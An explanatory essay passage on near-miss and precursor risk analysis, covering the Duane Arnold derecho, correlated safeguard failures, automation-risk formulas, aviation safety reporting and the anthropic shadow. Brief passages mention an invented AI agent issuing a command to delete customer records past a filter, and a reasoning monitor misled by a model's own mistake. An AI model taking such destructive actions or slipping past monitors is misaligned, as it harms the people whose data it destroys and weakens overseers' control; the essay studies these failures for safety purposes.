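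Some of the failures are discovered only later. A reactor might shut down without trouble, and a routine test 20 days afterwards might reveal that an emergency pump had been broken all along. The analyst then treats the pump as broken on the day of the shutdown, even though nobody needed it then.

On August 10, 2020, a windstorm hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its outside power lines. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered the safety equipment. That evening, storm debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water for one generator, and operators opened a bypass. Outside power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours. The core was unharmed, and inspectors found no significant violations.

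*Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) treats the loss of outside power and the clogged strainer as certain, and a fire pump under maintenance as unavailable. Both generators ran throughout, but the analysis still gives them their usual chance of failing. It estimates the chance of core damage at about 1 in 1,250, with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. In the most likely route to damage, both generators fail, then both of the pumps that can force water into the reactor at high pressure fail, and nobody restores power within half an hour.

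This is the risk once the storm has struck. If such storms hit the plant once a century, the yearly risk from them would be about 1 in 125,000. When the NRC considered whether similar plants needed urgent changes, it used the normal frequency of such power losses instead of assuming one would happen.

The same model can estimate the value of a safeguard that nobody used. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, American plants bought portable pumps and generators. Duane Arnold's operators discussed moving theirs into position after the storm and decided not to. Hunter calculates that without this equipment available, the chance of core damage would have been about 1 in 130, ten times higher. A list of cases in which safeguards worked would not include this equipment, because it was not used.

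But the tenfold figure depends on limited data. Early results suggested that portable equipment breaks down more often than permanent equipment, so Hunter tripled its failure rates. If the true rates were ten times those of permanent equipment, the overall risk would be 57% higher than his main estimate. If operators were five times as likely to make mistakes with portable equipment, the risk would be 135% higher. He also had to add several things missing from the standard model, including the operators' ability to bypass a clogged strainer. The method can't estimate the probability of a route to disaster that nobody has included in the model.

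Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors, or near misses, in the ten years to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so a simple count is a poor measure of danger. He found no significant increase over the decade and takes this as a sign that the industry's risk management works. That conclusion is too strong, because with an average of about seven precursors a year, a rise of a third could easily go undetected, and there is no comparison group of plants without risk management.

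### When barriers fail together

In an invented example, an AI agent issues a command that would delete a company's customer records. A filter misses 5% of such commands, the person reviewing them wrongly approves 10%, and the backup fails 2% of the time. If these failures are independent, 1 in 10,000 such commands (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02) would permanently delete the records.

One night the filter misses a command and the person rejects it. Someone might log this as a success for human approval. A precursor analyst would treat the filter's failure as certain and multiply the other two failure probabilities, 0.10 × 0.02, to get a risk of 1 in 500. That is twenty times the risk from an ordinary dangerous command.

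But multiplying is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose all three depend on the same login system, which is down 1% of the time. When it is down, the filter stops checking, commands go through without approval and the backup fails. If each barrier's total failure rate is the same as before, testing them one at a time would reveal no difference.

| | Independent failures | Shared login system |
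|---|---|---|
| All three barriers fail | 0.01% | 1% |
| The other two fail, once the filter has failed | 0.2% | 20% |

The shared system makes losing the records a hundred times more likely. The second row rises by the same factor because a fifth of the filter's failures now happen during an outage. The person's rejection shows there was no outage that night, but the company needs to prepare for the next time the filter fails.

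At Duane Arnold, the shared cause was the storm, which loaded both cooling-water strainers with debris. One clogged, and the pressure across the other reached 11 pounds per square inch, against a limit of 15. Hunter therefore used figures for environmental events, in which about one strainer failure in eight affects both strainers. The Anthropic monitor that read a model's reasoning failed in a similar way, because the model's mistake also misled the monitor.

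### Separating failure from harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a similar calculation for automated systems in general:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure becomes harm × average size of the harm.

They assume the middle term depends on how automated the system is. In one invented example, a lender processes 1,000 applications a month and its software fails on 3% of them. Each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. If the system runs almost unsupervised, 85% of the failures take effect and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If people review the larger loans and only 15% of the failures take effect, the expected loss is $225,000. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so a test of its accuracy would not show the difference.

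Separating the terms is useful because a company can often reduce the chance that a failure becomes harm without improving its model, for example by adding an approval step or a faster way to switch the system off. But the formula can easily mislead, as their main real example shows. In August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty software update. Srivastava and Sah take the firm's maximum exposure as $500 million and the chance that a failure becomes harm as 90%. They divide 440 by 0.9 × 500 and conclude that the update had a 98% chance of failing.

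This treats a loss that happened once as if it were the average loss over many updates. By the same reasoning, anyone whose house burned down could conclude that a fire had been almost certain. If only one update in 1,000 went wrong, the expected loss per update would be $450,000, and the day of the failure would look the same. A precursor analyst would treat the failure as certain, because it happened, and ask only how the remaining controls might have performed.

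Srivastava and Sah leave testing their framework to later work. They say researchers would need the number of systems in use, including those without incidents, and logs of failures that somebody caught in time. Researchers would also need to know how automated each system was when it failed, which most AI incident databases don't record. Srivastava and Sah suggest collecting more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation. The registry of agent incidents described earlier had only 25 records with an approval step.

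The framework also assumes that automation doesn't change how often the software fails. Srivastava and Sah admit that this may be wrong for Knight, since a firm that trusts its automation may test it less.

### What pilots report

Aviation has collected logs of this kind for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after a misunderstanding between its pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA (2021), a United crew had misunderstood their instructions in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

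In 1976 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and NASA alerts whoever can fix the problem.

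By the end of 2023, the Aviation Safety Reporting System had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. After one of that year's alerts, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed piece of pavement for a taxiway. Another alert showed that pilots' and controllers' charts gave different directions for a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while they wait, and the FAA arranged a correction.

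Nobody can say how many crashes these changes prevented. But a chart that contradicts the controller's chart is plainly dangerous and easy to correct, so a single report justifies correcting it.

The reports are much less useful for measuring danger. The FAA warns that they "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Some people have never heard of the system, and others report mainly to protect themselves from punishment. Nobody checks most of the accounts, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. The annual number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet rather than because flying had become safer. By 2023 it was almost back to its old level.

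### Asking how it could have been worse

The United crew's escape was a warning because it is easy to imagine the flight ending in a crash. Psychologists call a thought about how an event could have gone worse a downward counterfactual. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, has turned such thoughts into a method for finding disasters that have not happened yet. He argues that people who survive a scare tend to think about how it could have gone better, and so miss much of what they could learn from it.

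The analyst starts with a real event and changes one detail at a time, such as the hour, the wind or an operator's decision, looking for changes that would have made the outcome much worse. In a 2017 report for Lloyd's, the London insurance market, Woo and two colleagues proposed attaching probabilities to these alternatives. Insurers could then learn from the many possible outcomes of an event as well as the actual one.

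Hurricane Ivan threatened New Orleans in September 2004, eleven months before Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. Ivan came ashore in Alabama instead, so New Orleans's recorded losses for that year look small. An analyst could simulate Ivan 100 times from a few days before landfall, with slightly different winds each time. If ten of those storms flooded the city at a cost of $100 billion each and the rest caused no losses, the average loss across all 100 would be $10 billion.

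Ivan is an easy example to pick in hindsight, after Katrina. Nearly every event could have been worse, and a list of frightening possibilities without probabilities doesn't help anyone decide what to spend money on. Looking only for worse outcomes also exaggerates the danger. An analyst who reruns the storms that missed should also rerun the ones that hit, because some of those would have missed.

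Software makes such reruns easier, and Anthropic's restarts of a recorded break-in usually went worse than the original run.

### Disasters that leave no observers

An analyst can imagine worse versions of an event only if somebody survived to record it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes history a misleading guide to the worst disasters. They called the missing part of the record the anthropic shadow. (The name refers to reasoning about what observers can see, and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

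Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, each with a 50% chance of a catastrophe such as a giant asteroid impact. Intelligent life survives or later appears on only 10% of the planets that are hit. Of the 550 planets with observers, 500 had no catastrophe and 50, or 9%, did. Observers who took 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

In general, if the chance of a catastrophe is P and the chance that observers exist afterwards is Q, the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, because hardly any observers would find a catastrophe in their past, however common catastrophes were.

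Critics accept the arithmetic but deny that it should worry us more. Suppose we see no catastrophe in our past and want to know whether the risk was 50% or 10%.

| Out of 1,000 planets | If the risk is 50% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 500 | 900 |
| Catastrophe, with observers afterwards | 50 | 10 |
| Catastrophe, with no observers afterwards | 450 | 90 |

A clean history occurs on 900 planets if the risk is 10% and on 500 if it is 50%, so by ordinary reasoning our own clean history favours the lower risk by a ratio of 1.8. Someone who corrects for the shadow looks only at planets with observers. Of these, 99% have a clean history if the risk is 10%, and 91% do if it is 50%. The ratio is then only 1.09, so our history is almost no evidence for the lower risk.

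The correction leaves out that observers are more likely to exist if the risk is low. Observers exist on 910 planets if the risk is low, compared with 550 if it is high, a ratio of 1.65. Multiplying that by 1.09 gives 1.8 again. On this view, our survival is itself evidence of safety, and the shadow disappears.

The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that being alive can tell us something, even if a defender replies that we could never have found ourselves dead. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, he should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he would not have been alive to notice if they had hit him.

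The reply is harder to dismiss if the universe is so large that observers would exist somewhere whatever the true risk is. Some philosophers then reason as if they were drawn at random from all existing observers, which seems to bring back the anthropic shadow. Jessica Taylor argued in a 2023 essay that there is no shadow in a wide range of cases, even under this rule. If catastrophes are common, most observers live early, before one has struck their planet, so finding ourselves late in a long history is evidence that catastrophes are rare. The answer still depends on which observers we count, and philosophers have not agreed on that.

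For most safeguards the dispute hardly matters, because a plane crash or reactor accident leaves plenty of people elsewhere alive to count it. Even for a catastrophe with a 10% chance of happening and a 90% chance of leaving observers if it did, the factor is only 1.1.

Survivorship bias may not matter much for natural extinction either. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on the natural extinction risk from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, we would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, so they concluded that it is probably lower. This is the calculation behind the rule of three, with 10% in place of 5%. They also modelled survivorship bias and judged it unlikely to change their result much.

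They added that our long record of survival offers no such reassurance about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Even someone who completely rejects the anthropic shadow can conclude from those years only that the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war is below about 4%.
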